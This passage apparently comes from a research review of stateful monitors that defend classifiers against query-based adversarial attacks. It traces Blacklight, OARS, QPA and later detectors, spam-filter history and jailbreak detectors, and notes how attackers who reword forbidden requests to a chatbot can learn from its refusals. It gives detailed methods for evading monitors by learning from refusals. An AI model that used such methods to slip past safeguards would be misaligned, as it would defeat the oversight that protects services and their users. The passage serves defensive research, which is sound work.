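Chen and colleagues also designed the first attack aimed specifically at such detectors, which they called query blinding. An attacker who wants the label of a picture x sends a disguised version instead and infers the label of x from the answer. Most of their disguises were random changes to things like brightness, contrast or angle, and the attacker simply assumed that x would get the same label. They also trained a neural network to produce disguises that differed as much as possible from one another while keeping the label. They added each disguise to the label-only NES attack, with these results:

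| Disguise | Attacks that succeeded | Average detections per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0% | none succeeded |
| Rotation | 7% | 198 |
| Brightness | 55% | 264 |
| Stronger brightness change | 43% | 481 |
| Learned disguise | 76% | 97 |

Even the best of these disguises needed about 97 accounts per adversarial image. One reason is that the encoder had learned to give similar codes to altered versions of a picture. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with plain pixel distance, the learned disguise triggered only 12 detections. Disguises also make the classifier's answers less accurate, so the attacker needs more queries, and each one is another chance to get caught. The stronger brightness change therefore led to more detections.

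The detector's designers found a way past it when the classifier returns probabilities as well as labels. To estimate the probabilities for a picture x without sending x itself, the attacker picks a random direction r and sends two pictures far from x, at x + d·r and x + (d + ε)·r. If the probabilities change in roughly a straight line, those at x are approximately y₀ + (d/ε)(y₀ − y₁), where y₀ and y₁ are the classifier's outputs for the first and second pictures. The attacker uses a new direction each time, so the pairs lie far from one another and no picture has 50 close neighbours. Blacklight would probably catch this attack, because it needs only one earlier match and the two pictures in a pair are close together.

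Attackers face the same tradeoff with Blacklight, because noise strong enough to evade detection can also make an attack fail. The default noise in the label-only attack has a σ of 0.001, which moves a pixel by about 0.2 on the 0-to-255 scale and carries it over a rounding boundary about 0.4% of the time. About 8% of the 20-value segments then change, so a picture and its noisy copy should share about 46 of their 50 hashes. Ten times as much noise would change over half the segments and leave only about 22 matches, too few to flag. But an earlier version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding noise of that strength to every query cut the success rate of both versions of NES to zero. Some Boundary and other attacks still succeeded with the extra noise, but Blacklight detected all of them.

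In their strongest test, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything except the secret random values, and who changed at least one pixel in every segment by a full rounding step. These pictures got past Blacklight, but the attack never succeeded because changes that large hid the small differences the attack was trying to measure. Without the salt, an attacker who first worked out the rounding boundaries succeeded up to 25% of the time.

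Attackers evaded detection more often when they could accept a more visibly altered picture. When the limit on alteration was 20% instead of 5%, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary attacks. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised the detection rate to 95%, but also raised false positives from zero to 0.74% of requests.

The developers of each defence designed all of these tests. A separate team, Feng and colleagues, later confirmed that query blinding failed against Blacklight. But blinding chooses its disguises at random and does not adjust them after a refusal. Chen and colleagues had considered whether an attacker could study their encoder by watching which pictures led to a ban. They calculated that the attacker would learn only about 5.6 bits of information from each account, and expected such an attack to need thousands of accounts.

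### Waiting for the table to empty

No service can store fingerprints forever. A million of them take up about 2 gigabytes, and Li and colleagues assume a service will empty its table every day or two. An attacker can therefore stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack needed an average of 1,092 resets to succeed this way, or about three years with daily resets. In the 2020 version, the slowest of the five attacks needed 65,837 resets, or about 180 years.

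The fastest attack sent only 1,125 queries in those three years, so the attacker got roughly one useful answer a day. The estimate depends heavily on how often the service empties its table and how many answers the attack needs. If the service emptied its table every hour, the same attack would take 46 days. If an attack needed a tenth as many answers, it would take under four months even with daily resets.

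In 2022, Blacklight had the best results yet for a stateful defence of image classifiers, with an attack success rate of zero and a three-year wait for attackers. Li and colleagues warned that it was "not future-proof", because it would miss any attack that could progress without sending very similar pictures. A year later, Feng and colleagues raised attack success rates against Blacklight to almost 100% by learning from its refusals.

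## How were the image defences broken, and what came after?

Blacklight refuses any picture that is too similar to an earlier one, so an attacker learns something about the similarity limit from each refusal. In 2023, Feng and colleagues built an attack that uses this information, which they call oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS). In computer science, an oracle is anything that answers questions the asker cannot answer alone, and here the oracle is the defence.

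### Finding the distance the service tolerates

OARS is an add-on for existing query-based attacks, such as those that use noisy copies of a picture to decide how to change it. The attacker first looks for the smallest amount of noise that gets past the defence. The attacker typically sends 20 copies with noise from the middle of the possible range and counts the refusals. If the service refuses more than about one in 20, the attacker tries more noise, and otherwise less. Each round halves the remaining range, so ten rounds, or 200 queries, are enough to find the limit quite precisely.

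The attacker then runs the attack with noise just above that limit. Some copies still land too close to an earlier picture, and when the service refuses one, the attacker replaces it with a new random copy. OARS tunes the step length in the same way, and ends the search for the decision boundary before the midpoints get too close together.

OARS probably works better than query blinding's random disguises because it increases the noise the attack already uses for measuring. The attacker knows exactly what noise each copy contains and can account for it, so the estimate becomes less precise but still points in roughly the right direction.

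Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and ran them against Blacklight, PIHA, Chen and colleagues' account-based detector, and a detector that protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. They tried 100 inputs for each combination, with up to 100,000 queries per input. The defences stayed on throughout, and the attacks used no information about which defence was running. Without OARS, all six attacks failed every time against Blacklight. With it, they succeeded this often:

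| Attack on Blacklight, with OARS | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | 93% | 84% | 96% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 50% | 77% |
| QEBA | 98% | 50% | 93% |
| SurFree | 81% | 93% | 98% |
| Boundary | 98% | 38% | 73% |

Some of the other defences were already vulnerable to standard attacks. NES succeeded 39% of the time against PIHA on celebrity faces, and SurFree succeeded 91% of the time against the malware defence. OARS raised the success rate of at least one attack to 99% or more for every defence and dataset.

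Some attacks needed only half of the method, replacing refused pictures without any tuning. On CIFAR-10, this was enough for SurFree to reach 79% success against Blacklight, because it searches in random directions and one direction is about as good as another. NES, which has to average many measurements around one point, stayed at 0% until Feng and colleagues also tuned the noise.

Most successful attacks took fewer than 10,000 queries. NES on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,540 against Blacklight and about 900 against an undefended classifier. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of that attack. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. An attacker using OARS also doesn't need to wait for Blacklight's table to empty. Blacklight's developers had estimated that attackers would have to wait three years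 for it to empty enough times.

Attackers could evade Chen and colleagues' detector without OARS by changing accounts after each ban. Newer attacks need few enough queries to make this practical. On average, Square needed two accounts and SurFree three, while HopSkipJump needed the most, 21. These numbers include one account that the attacker uses up to find out whether the service bans accounts and whether it keeps a separate history for each.

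### Changing the settings

Feng and colleagues then tried to repair Blacklight by making it also refuse pictures that were less similar to earlier ones. They raised the largest distance that counts as a match from 0.5 to 0.7, where 0 means identical fingerprints and 1 means nothing in common. False positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of requests, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks found the new limit and spaced their pictures further apart.

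They also changed the length of the segments and the coarseness of the rounding while keeping false positives at 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced Blacklight's fingerprints with two well-known perceptual hashes in turn, one of them Facebook's, NES succeeded 99% of the time against one and 96% against the other. Running Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10 lowered success rates somewhat, to between 63% and 95%. OARS treats the pair as one defence with one limit.

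A service could also hide its refusals by returning a random label instead. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but they expected an attacker to detect the random answers statistically. They also pointed out that if someone sent the same unaltered photograph twice, the service would mislabel it the second time.

### When a refusal gives away the secret

Database researchers had already met the same problem. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a solution for query auditors. In a Stanford thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) explains that earlier researchers had overlooked what refusals reveal, and that an attacker could use some of their auditors to uncover the private data of a large share of the people in a database.

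Shmatikov gives an example that he credits to Nissim. Suppose three employees' bonuses are secret, and the auditor must stop anyone from working out any of them. An attacker asks for the total and learns that it is $15,000. The attacker then asks for the largest bonus, and the auditor refuses.

If the largest bonus were 7, the auditor could safely have answered, because the attacker would not know who received it or how the other two shared the remaining 8. The largest bonus can't be less than 5, since three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15. If it is exactly 5, all three bonuses are 5, and the answer would reveal them. The auditor has a reason to refuse only in that case, so the refusal reveals all three bonuses anyway.

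A refusal leaks nothing if the attacker could have predicted it. Let q₁, …, qₜ be the questions so far and a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ the answers already given. The auditor's decision on question qₜ must then have the form

decision = g(q₁, …, qₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where g does not look at the secret data. Kenthapadi and colleagues call such an auditor simulatable, because anyone who knows the questions and answers could run a copy of it. In the example, it would refuse to name the largest bonus to anyone who already knew that the total was 15, whatever the bonuses were. This costs honest users something, since the auditor also refuses in all the cases where an answer would have been harmless.

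Blacklight's refusals do not meet this condition, because they depend on the secret random values in its fingerprints and on other users' pictures. If the service refuses a picture the first time someone sends it, that person learns that somebody else has probably sent a similar one, so a shared history can also leak a little about innocent users.

Making an image monitor simulatable would not stop OARS, though. An auditor protects secret data and can make its rule public, but Blacklight's attacker wants to learn the rule. If a service published its similarity measure and threshold and judged each user only against that user's own pictures, a refusal would reveal nothing new. But the attacker could work out exactly how far apart to space the pictures without querying the service. This design works only if pictures spaced that far apart are useless to an attacker. Otherwise the service has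 to keep its rule secret and limit how many refusals an attacker can collect.

### Making refusals expensive

A service can limit the number of refused queries by penalising the accounts that send them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers had evaluated attacks wrongly by counting all queries equally. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter risks little with a query the filter accepts, but a query it flags may lead the service to slow down or suspend the account. Existing attacks sent many flagged queries, probably too many to work against a real security system.

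Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that sent 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, while others needed far more. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, objects that the stealthier versions still sent a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the attacks could send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that unflagged queries also cost money.

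Both objections depend on the prices of queries and accounts. Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent, and each flagged query also costs the attacker a $1 account. An attack that sends 10,000 queries and has 1,000 flagged costs $1,010. A stealthier attack that sends a million queries and has only 100 flagged costs $1,100. If accounts cost $10, the first attack costs about $10,000 and the second $2,000.

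Applied to stateful monitors, this way of counting shows why OARS needed so few resources against Blacklight. Blacklight never bans anyone, so each refusal uses up only a query. If each refusal also closed an account, a round of tuning in which the service refused half of the 200 queries would use up 100 accounts.

A gentler rule might ban an account after 20 refusals. At Blacklight's measured false positive rate of 0.37% per request, an innocent user who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures can expect about four refusals and would almost never reach 20. But an attacker could take 19 refusals on each account and finish tuning with six accounts. The rule would also ban innocent people who send video frames, because their false positives come many in a row. Punishing refusals works best where accounts are hard to obtain, as did Chen and colleagues' original design.

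### What the similarity threshold can and cannot do

Feng and colleagues' repairs ran into a conflict between catching attackers and sparing innocent users. In a separate paper, members of the same team tried to work out how severe this conflict must be. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, consider a monitor that turns each picture x into a code H(x) and flags two pictures whose codes are within a distance τ of each other. They assume that the code never distorts distances beyond certain limits:

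K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The double bars mean distance. K_L and K_U are the least and most that the code can stretch the distance between two pictures.

The attacker sends a picture and then a copy with random noise δ. The monitor can only catch the copy if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L, since otherwise the codes are more than τ apart. But the monitor also flags any two innocent pictures that are within τ/K_U of each other. If M is the average distance between innocent pictures, a monitor with a false positive rate of α_fp cannot set τ/K_U higher than M/(1 − α_fp), or too many innocent pairs would match. Putting these together gives the main result, a ceiling on the detection rate α_det:

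α_det ≤ P[ ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α_fp) ]

The probability that the monitor catches a noisy copy is at most the probability that the noise is shorter than a certain length. That length grows with the typical distance between innocent pictures, the false positives the defender accepts, and how unevenly the code stretches distances. An attacker can lower this limit on detection by adding more noise.

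The ceiling is too high to be of much practical use. Suppose innocent 32×32 colour pictures are 20 units apart on average, and the code stretches all distances equally. With a false positive rate of 1%, the length in the formula is 20/0.99, or about 20.2. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% increases this length by less than 1%. An attacker would have to shift each colour value by about 36% of the full brightness range to make noise that long, far more than any of these attacks need. For shorter noise, the formula allows almost perfect detection.

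The threshold has to be much tighter than the one the formula gives. One reason is that the formula uses the average distance between innocent pictures, whereas false positives come from the closest pairs. Another is that α_fp is the false positive rate for a single pair, but a service with a million stored pictures compares each new one with all of them. To refuse only 0.1% of innocent requests, it must mistakenly match only about one pair in a billion, if we treat the comparisons as independent.

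Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight's and PIHA's codes on samples of up to a million innocent pictures, and detection on noisy copies of 100 pictures. For both codes, catching more copies always meant flagging more innocent pictures, and this trade-off worsened as the noise grew. On ImageNet, both did poorly once the noise exceeded about 1% of the brightness range per colour value. PIHA did better than Blacklight, which Hooda and colleagues link to its more uneven stretching.

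But the noise also harms the attacker, because Hooda and colleagues found that gradients estimated with more noise moved the classifier less towards a mistake. A similarity defence can succeed if its threshold is wide enough that attackers who stay outside it learn too little to make progress. OARS succeeded against Blacklight and PIHA because their thresholds were too narrow, and raising Blacklight's to 0.7 was not enough.

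### Looking at the whole sequence

An attacker using OARS makes each new picture just different enough from every earlier one to avoid detection, but hundreds of such pictures still form an unusual group. *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for such groups. It links each new picture to the most similar earlier one, unless the two differ about as much as unrelated pictures usually do. The links form clusters, and an attack produces a tree-like one. Many noisy copies surround one picture, then the attack takes a step and more copies surround the next.

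QPA scores a cluster by adding up the similarities along its links, so weak evidence accumulates as it does with suspicion scores in a conversation. A standard statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high totals. If a cluster has more than 15 pictures, a small neural network then checks whether its shape and similarities look like those of an attack. The system keeps the 20 highest-scoring clusters in memory, moves the others to disk, and deletes everything after 24 hours.

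In one OARS attack on ImageNet, over 97% of the attacker's pictures got past Blacklight, and the attack succeeded after 3,075 queries. Against QPA, the same attack stopped after 614 queries because it could no longer find a change that the service would accept. Across four datasets and six attacks, OARS succeeded 4% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. In a separate test with ordinary attacks, where 1% of the traffic was malicious, QPA refused 0.04% of innocent requests.

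Square and QEBA had the highest success rates against QPA, at 20% and 18% respectively, both on CIFAR-10. These attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before there is a cluster large enough to judge. QPA needed about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, whereas Blacklight and PIHA needed about five.

QPA also wrongly flagged far fewer innocent pictures that resemble one another. It flagged 0.23% of frames from 100 randomly chosen videos of people's faces, while Blacklight flagged 32% and PIHA 24%. Blacklight's developers had measured a rate of only 1.74% on frames from celebrity videos. These rates probably depend heavily on how many of the tested frames come from the same second of video.

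These are strong results against OARS, but OARS was designed to find a limit on how similar two pictures can be. With QPA, the service refuses a picture based on the cluster it joins, so the attacker's tuning searches for a limit that keeps moving. The minimum cluster size is an obvious target for an attacker who knew about QPA, because pictures kept in groups of 15 or fewer would never reach the neural network. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained that network on examples of the same six attacks they used in the test.

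They considered two ways to evade QPA but argued against both without building either. One is to take larger steps, which they expected to ruin the attack. The other is to stop after a refusal and resume once the system deletes its history. They calculated that an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days at about 20 queries a day. But some attacks need far fewer queries. SurFree needed 167 on CIFAR-10 without a defence, which would take about eight days at the same rate.

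### Looking at the classifier's probabilities over time

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use a different clue, which is how the classifier's probability for the original label changes from query to query. As an attack progresses, this probability tends to drift, and each value helps predict the next. An attacker chooses each query according to the classifier's last answer, whereas frames from a security camera may look almost identical but aren't chosen that way.

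Their monitor works in two phases. The first groups similar pictures, using a looser rule than Blacklight's and some random rounding that makes the rule harder to learn. This phase accepts many false positives. Once a group has 15 pictures, the second phase takes the probability the model assigns to the first picture's label for each picture in the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series are related to earlier ones. If they are, the monitor flags the group. A service can do this even if it shows users only the final label, since it has the probabilities itself.

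Lee and colleagues tested the two-phase monitor on 100 attack sequences and 300 innocent ones for each of two datasets. The innocent sequences included security-camera frames and noisy copies of a single picture. On ImageNet, Blacklight caught all the attacks but also flagged 190 of the 300 innocent sequences. Tuned for overall accuracy, it flagged no innocent sequences but caught only 41 attacks. The two-phase monitor caught all 100 attacks and flagged no innocent sequences, and it did equally well on CIFAR-10. With only 300 innocent sequences per dataset, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1% per sequence.

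There is much less evidence that the new monitor stops adaptive attackers. Lee and colleagues ran OARS only against the first phase, with two attacks and 20 pictures from each dataset. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same experiment, OARS also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with the same two attacks. Lee and colleagues' smaller query budget does not explain the gap, because Feng and colleagues' successful attacks had needed only about 1,600 and 3,300 queries on average. OARS was probably weaker in this test than in Feng and colleagues' work, so its failure against the new monitor is not very reassuring.

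Nobody attacked the second phase in that study. An attacker might try to break up the pattern in the probabilities by changing the order of the queries. The attacker can send the noisy copies for one gradient estimate in any order, and could also mix copies from different stages or add similar pictures as decoys. It is hard to know without testing how much this would slow an attack.

Researchers have found more ways past Blacklight. Lee and colleagues changed one pixel in each segment so that fingerprints no longer matched, and combined this with the Boundary attack. The combined attack produced a mislabelled picture without the many trial queries that OARS needs. Lee and colleagues show only this one successful example and give no success rate. Blacklight's developers had earlier tested a similar disguise, and every attack failed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical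 Foundations* (2026) describes a new attack, which has a randomised version that varies its queries enough to avoid matching fingerprints.

Neither attack targeted QPA or the test on probabilities, and no published attack seems to have been designed against either. The two repairs are therefore roughly where Blacklight was in 2022. Each has done well against the best attack on its predecessors, and its developers have argued that the obvious ways around it would fail.

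### What carries over to text

In a small experiment, Feng and colleagues also tested an attack that swaps synonyms into film reviews. Blacklight stopped the ordinary version every time. When they used the refusals to adjust how heavily the attack edited each review, 78% of attacks succeeded, changing about a fifth of the words on average. An attacker who sends a chatbot many rewordings of a forbidden request could learn from refusals in much the same way.

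The conflict over false positives also applies to chatbots and is probably worse there, because thousands of people may ask a chatbot to fix the same error message. A similarity threshold wide enough to flag an attacker's rewordings could also flag many of these people.

All the image defences rely on the attacker having to send similar inputs. Someone who plans a conversation with a chatbot can learn from the content of each answer, so the next request can be about something else. If a service used QPA's linking method in the launch-date example, it would put the employee's freight question in a cluster of innocent questions from logistics clerks, and the advertising question in a separate cluster of innocent questions from advertising buyers.

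## What did spam filters gain from remembering senders?

Email providers have spent more than twenty years filtering messages from spammers who keep changing them to get past the filter. Spammers can reword a message as often as they like and send each copy from a different address, much as someone attacking a chatbot can reword requests and switch accounts. A provider can judge each email by its words alone, or also remember earlier emails and who sent them. Researchers have tested both approaches on real mail, so email gives a fairly good idea of how much a filter gains from memory and how attackers respond to it.

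### Judging each message by its words

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that learned from one user's mail. Graham, a programmer, had first tried writing rules by hand. Flagging every email that contained "click" would have caught 79.7% of his spam, but also 1.2% of his innocent emails. His new filter counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 innocent ones. From these counts it estimated the probability p that a message containing the word was spam. For each new message, it combined the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5:

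P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

The filter flagged a message if P was above 0.9. It missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 of Graham's spam messages and flagged none of his innocent ones.

Statisticians call this method naive Bayes, because it applies Bayes' theorem and naively treats the words as independent. Like Wald's test, it adds up weak evidence, but the evidence comes from the words of a single message. Innocent words lower the total, so padding a message with them works well against this method. In Graham's data, "promotion" had a spam probability of 0.99, "investment" 0.857 and "valuable" 0.823. A message in which the filter recognises only these three words scores 0.9996. If the spammer adds "shortest" and "mandatory", both at 0.047, the score falls to 0.87 and the message gets through.

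Graham expected spammers to have trouble finding words that would get their mail past the filters, because each user's filter would learn different ones. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for emailing him. But few users label enough mail to train a filter of their own, so a large provider may have to train one for everybody.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked two shared filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, a method that adjusts the weights of all the words together to separate spam from innocent mail. Both flagged 10% of innocent messages, although part of that rate came from users' labelling mistakes. Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

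| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with no feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 59 words, after 3,083 test emails | 20 words, after 4,262 test emails |
| Search for the best words | 29 words, after 61,982 test emails | 9 words, after 68,987 test emails |

Spammers who had to guess which words would get a message past the filter did best with words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. A spammer with feedback did better, but needed an inbox behind the filter to see which test emails arrived. The spammer first found two messages that differed by one word, where the filter blocked one and accepted the other. The spammer then added dictionary words to the blocked message, one at a time, and kept those that got it through. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to deliver 10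 million spam messages.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was much weaker against a spammer with feedback. Anyone who compared the filters only on recorded spam would therefore have chosen the one more vulnerable to attack.

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filters often. Words from the quick search reduced the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63%, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by 99.8%. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the same list of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek admitted that they were assuming, and hoping, that a provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

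Retraining also creates a new way to attack the filter. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of a filter's training messages could make it unusable. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to anticipate the spammer instead. They modelled filtering as a game in which every change to a message harms the spammer's interests in some way, such as by weakening the sales pitch. The spammer finds the least harmful set of changes that would get the message through, and makes them only if delivery is worth more than the harm. The filter can predict these changes and is more likely to block mail that appears to contain them. In their experiments, this could work far better than an ordinary filter. But the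 model assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose, and they mainly analysed a single move by each.

### Remembering the message

A spammer usually sends the same pitch to many people, so providers can compare mail across recipients. Razor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) do this by collecting short codes computed from the messages that many mail servers receive. Razor relies on people to report spam, and DCC counts how many recipients got the same message.

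If the code is an exact checksum, changing one letter produces a completely different code. Graham predicted that spammers would respond to checksums by filling in templates with varying words. Ramachandran and Feamster, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, later listed this as a general weakness of content filtering, because spammers can easily customise each email. A filter therefore needs fuzzy codes that still match after small changes, like the fingerprints Blacklight uses for pictures.

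Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Random text that helped a message get past checksums could therefore make a statistical filter more likely to flag it.

Another drawback of counting copies is that many innocent messages also go out in bulk. A shop's newsletter may reach as many inboxes as a fraudulent email. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google point out that some users want a given bulk email while others consider it spam. A provider that counts copies therefore needs to know which bulk senders to trust.

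### Remembering the sender

Blocklists record the network (IP) addresses of computers that have sent spam. A mail server can refuse a connection from a listed address without reading the message. *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting* (Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, 2007) tested two leading lists with spam traps, which are mail domains set up to attract spam. One trap received about 385,000 messages in a month, 35% of them from addresses on neither list. At a second trap, 10% of messages came from unlisted addresses. Most of the missing addresses that the lists eventually added had gone unlisted for about two weeks, and a spam campaign could be over by then.

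The lists fell behind because spammers had moved to botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Across 115 domains, about 10% of the IP addresses that sent spam on any given day had never appeared there before. Each computer also sent little spam to any one domain, so no single recipient saw enough to report it. Spammers sometimes stole blocks of addresses by giving other networks false routing information.

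Ramachandran and colleagues proposed remembering senders' behaviour instead of their addresses. Their system, SpamTracker, recorded which domains each address had sent mail to in the past six hours, and grouped addresses that wrote to similar sets of domains. A new address got a high spam score if it behaved like a group of known spammers. A botnet can replace its computers, but computers that work from the same mailing list still resemble one another. SpamTracker links senders much as a monitor for all traffic tries to link accounts.

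The results were modest. SpamTracker gave a high score to 65 of 620 emails that a commercial provider had accepted and a blocklist later identified as coming from spammers. A stricter threshold would have flagged only 10% of the mail the provider had rejected, and 5% of the mail it had accepted. Up to 15% of the accepted mail was probably spam too, so the researchers could not calculate a false positive rate. SpamTracker also had little data to use, because only about 15% of spamming addresses sent mail to more than one of the domains it monitored.

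In 2009, Hao, Syed and colleagues, in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, came closer to measuring what a sender's history adds. They used two weeks of logs from the security company McAfee, which covered about 25 million emails a day. SNARE ignores the text of a message. It can judge a sender from the first packet of data, using clues such as the distance between sender and recipient, the time of day, and how many other mail senders have nearby addresses. It can then add the message's length and number of recipients, and finally the sender's record over the past 24 hours. Hao and colleagues fixed recall at 70% of spam and compared the false positive rates:

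| What SNARE used | Innocent messages flagged |
|---|---|
| First packet only | 0.44% |
| First packet and message details | 0.29% |
| All of these and 24 hours of history | 0.20% |
| All available information, new addresses only | 5.2% |

With a day of history, SNARE flagged about a third fewer innocent messages than with the current message alone, while catching the same amount of spam. This understates the value of memory, because even the single-message result depends on what SNARE has learned about a sender's neighbours and network. But the false positive rate for addresses it had not seen before was 26 times the overall rate. Spammers' use of new addresses had made such addresses suspect, which mostly harmed innocent new senders.

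Real error rates were probably higher than these, because the test used only messages that McAfee's existing system was certain about and treated that system's labels as correct. Nobody in the study tried to evade SNARE, either. Hao and colleagues argued that spammers could fake each clue only by making their botnets less useful. For example, a spammer could match the usual distance between sender and recipient by having each computer write only to people nearby, but could not then direct the whole botnet at one region.

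### Proving who sent a message

Spammers can also forge the domain name in a sender's address, so that a message seems to come from a bank. Three standards make this harder. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that recipients can check. DMARC lets the owner tell recipients what to do with messages that fail these checks. Together they improve linkability, because a provider can keep a record for a domain even when its mail comes from many IP addresses.

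*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Bradley Taylor, 2006) describes a reputation system that Google built on SPF and DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM. According to a mailing-list summary of the paper, *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), the system scored each sender from 0% to 100% by how much of its mail was not spam, combining users' reports with the filter's earlier verdicts. Most senders scored either below 5% or above 80%, so the service could settle many cases by reputation and leave the rest to a statistical filter.

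Authentication shows where a message came from but doesn't show whether it is spam. About 40% of the spam in Google's data already passed some form of authentication. Wong, who directed the council promoting SPF, foresaw this. His white paper, *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, lists in its contents a section for spammers, with entries such as "Buy your own domains" and "Try to fake out reputation services".

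In 2024, large mailbox providers including Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"* reports that the providers also set a limit of 0.3% on spam complaints, though they delayed enforcing the new rules. This limit works because bulk senders send enough mail for their complaint rate to be meaningful, whereas one complaint about a person who sent four emails is very little evidence.

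### What a new account costs

Spammers who can't build a good reputation can use an email service's instead. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers opening thousands of accounts at reputable free email services, whose outgoing mail passes authentication. The services asked new users to solve puzzles that were hard for computers, so spammers paid people to solve them or tricked them into doing it.

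Social networks also had a market in ready-made accounts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought accounts from this market for ten months with Twitter's permission. The security news site Krebs on Security (2013) reports that they bought more than 121,000 accounts from at least 27 sellers, at $10 to $200 per thousand. An article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police force, gives the typical price as $40 per thousand. According to The Daily Dot, these sellers had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

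At $40 per thousand, the 288 accounts that the Boundary attack used up against Chen and colleagues' image monitor would cost about $12, and the 6,377 that the label-only NES attack used up would cost $255.

Accounts with some history cost much more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, with a median asking price of $157. At that price, 288 accounts would cost about $45,000. The comparison is rough, because buyers are probably paying for followers as well as trust. Still, it suggests that a service can make attacks much more expensive by limiting what new accounts may do. The drawback is that many innocent users are also new, as SNARE's results show.

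DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that account sellers have continued to expand since late 2024, and that fraudulent email addresses help people open fraudulent accounts on other services, including AI platforms. AI companies can raise the price of these accounts by checking customers' identities.

### Retraining against jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks resemble bulk mail. A universal jailbreak is a block of text that gets a model to answer almost any harmful question added to it, so people share and reuse it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector could keep up as these jailbreaks changed. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent prompts from February to December 2023. For a detector trained only on the first month, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

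They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on that week's prompts as if they were correct. This cut missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1% per prompt, and worked as well as having people label every prompt. The detector had started with a month of human labels. With only a week of them, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

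Such a detector has a kind of memory, since old prompts affect how it classifies new ones. It stores information about what attacks look like, but not who sent them or what else that person asked. It would still classify the freight question in the launch-date example in isolation.

The 0.3% figure also depends on attackers reusing material. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that drew on 76 texts from a sharing website, favoring popular or fast-rising ones and adding a different harmful question each time. The detector therefore had many chances to learn each text. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers.

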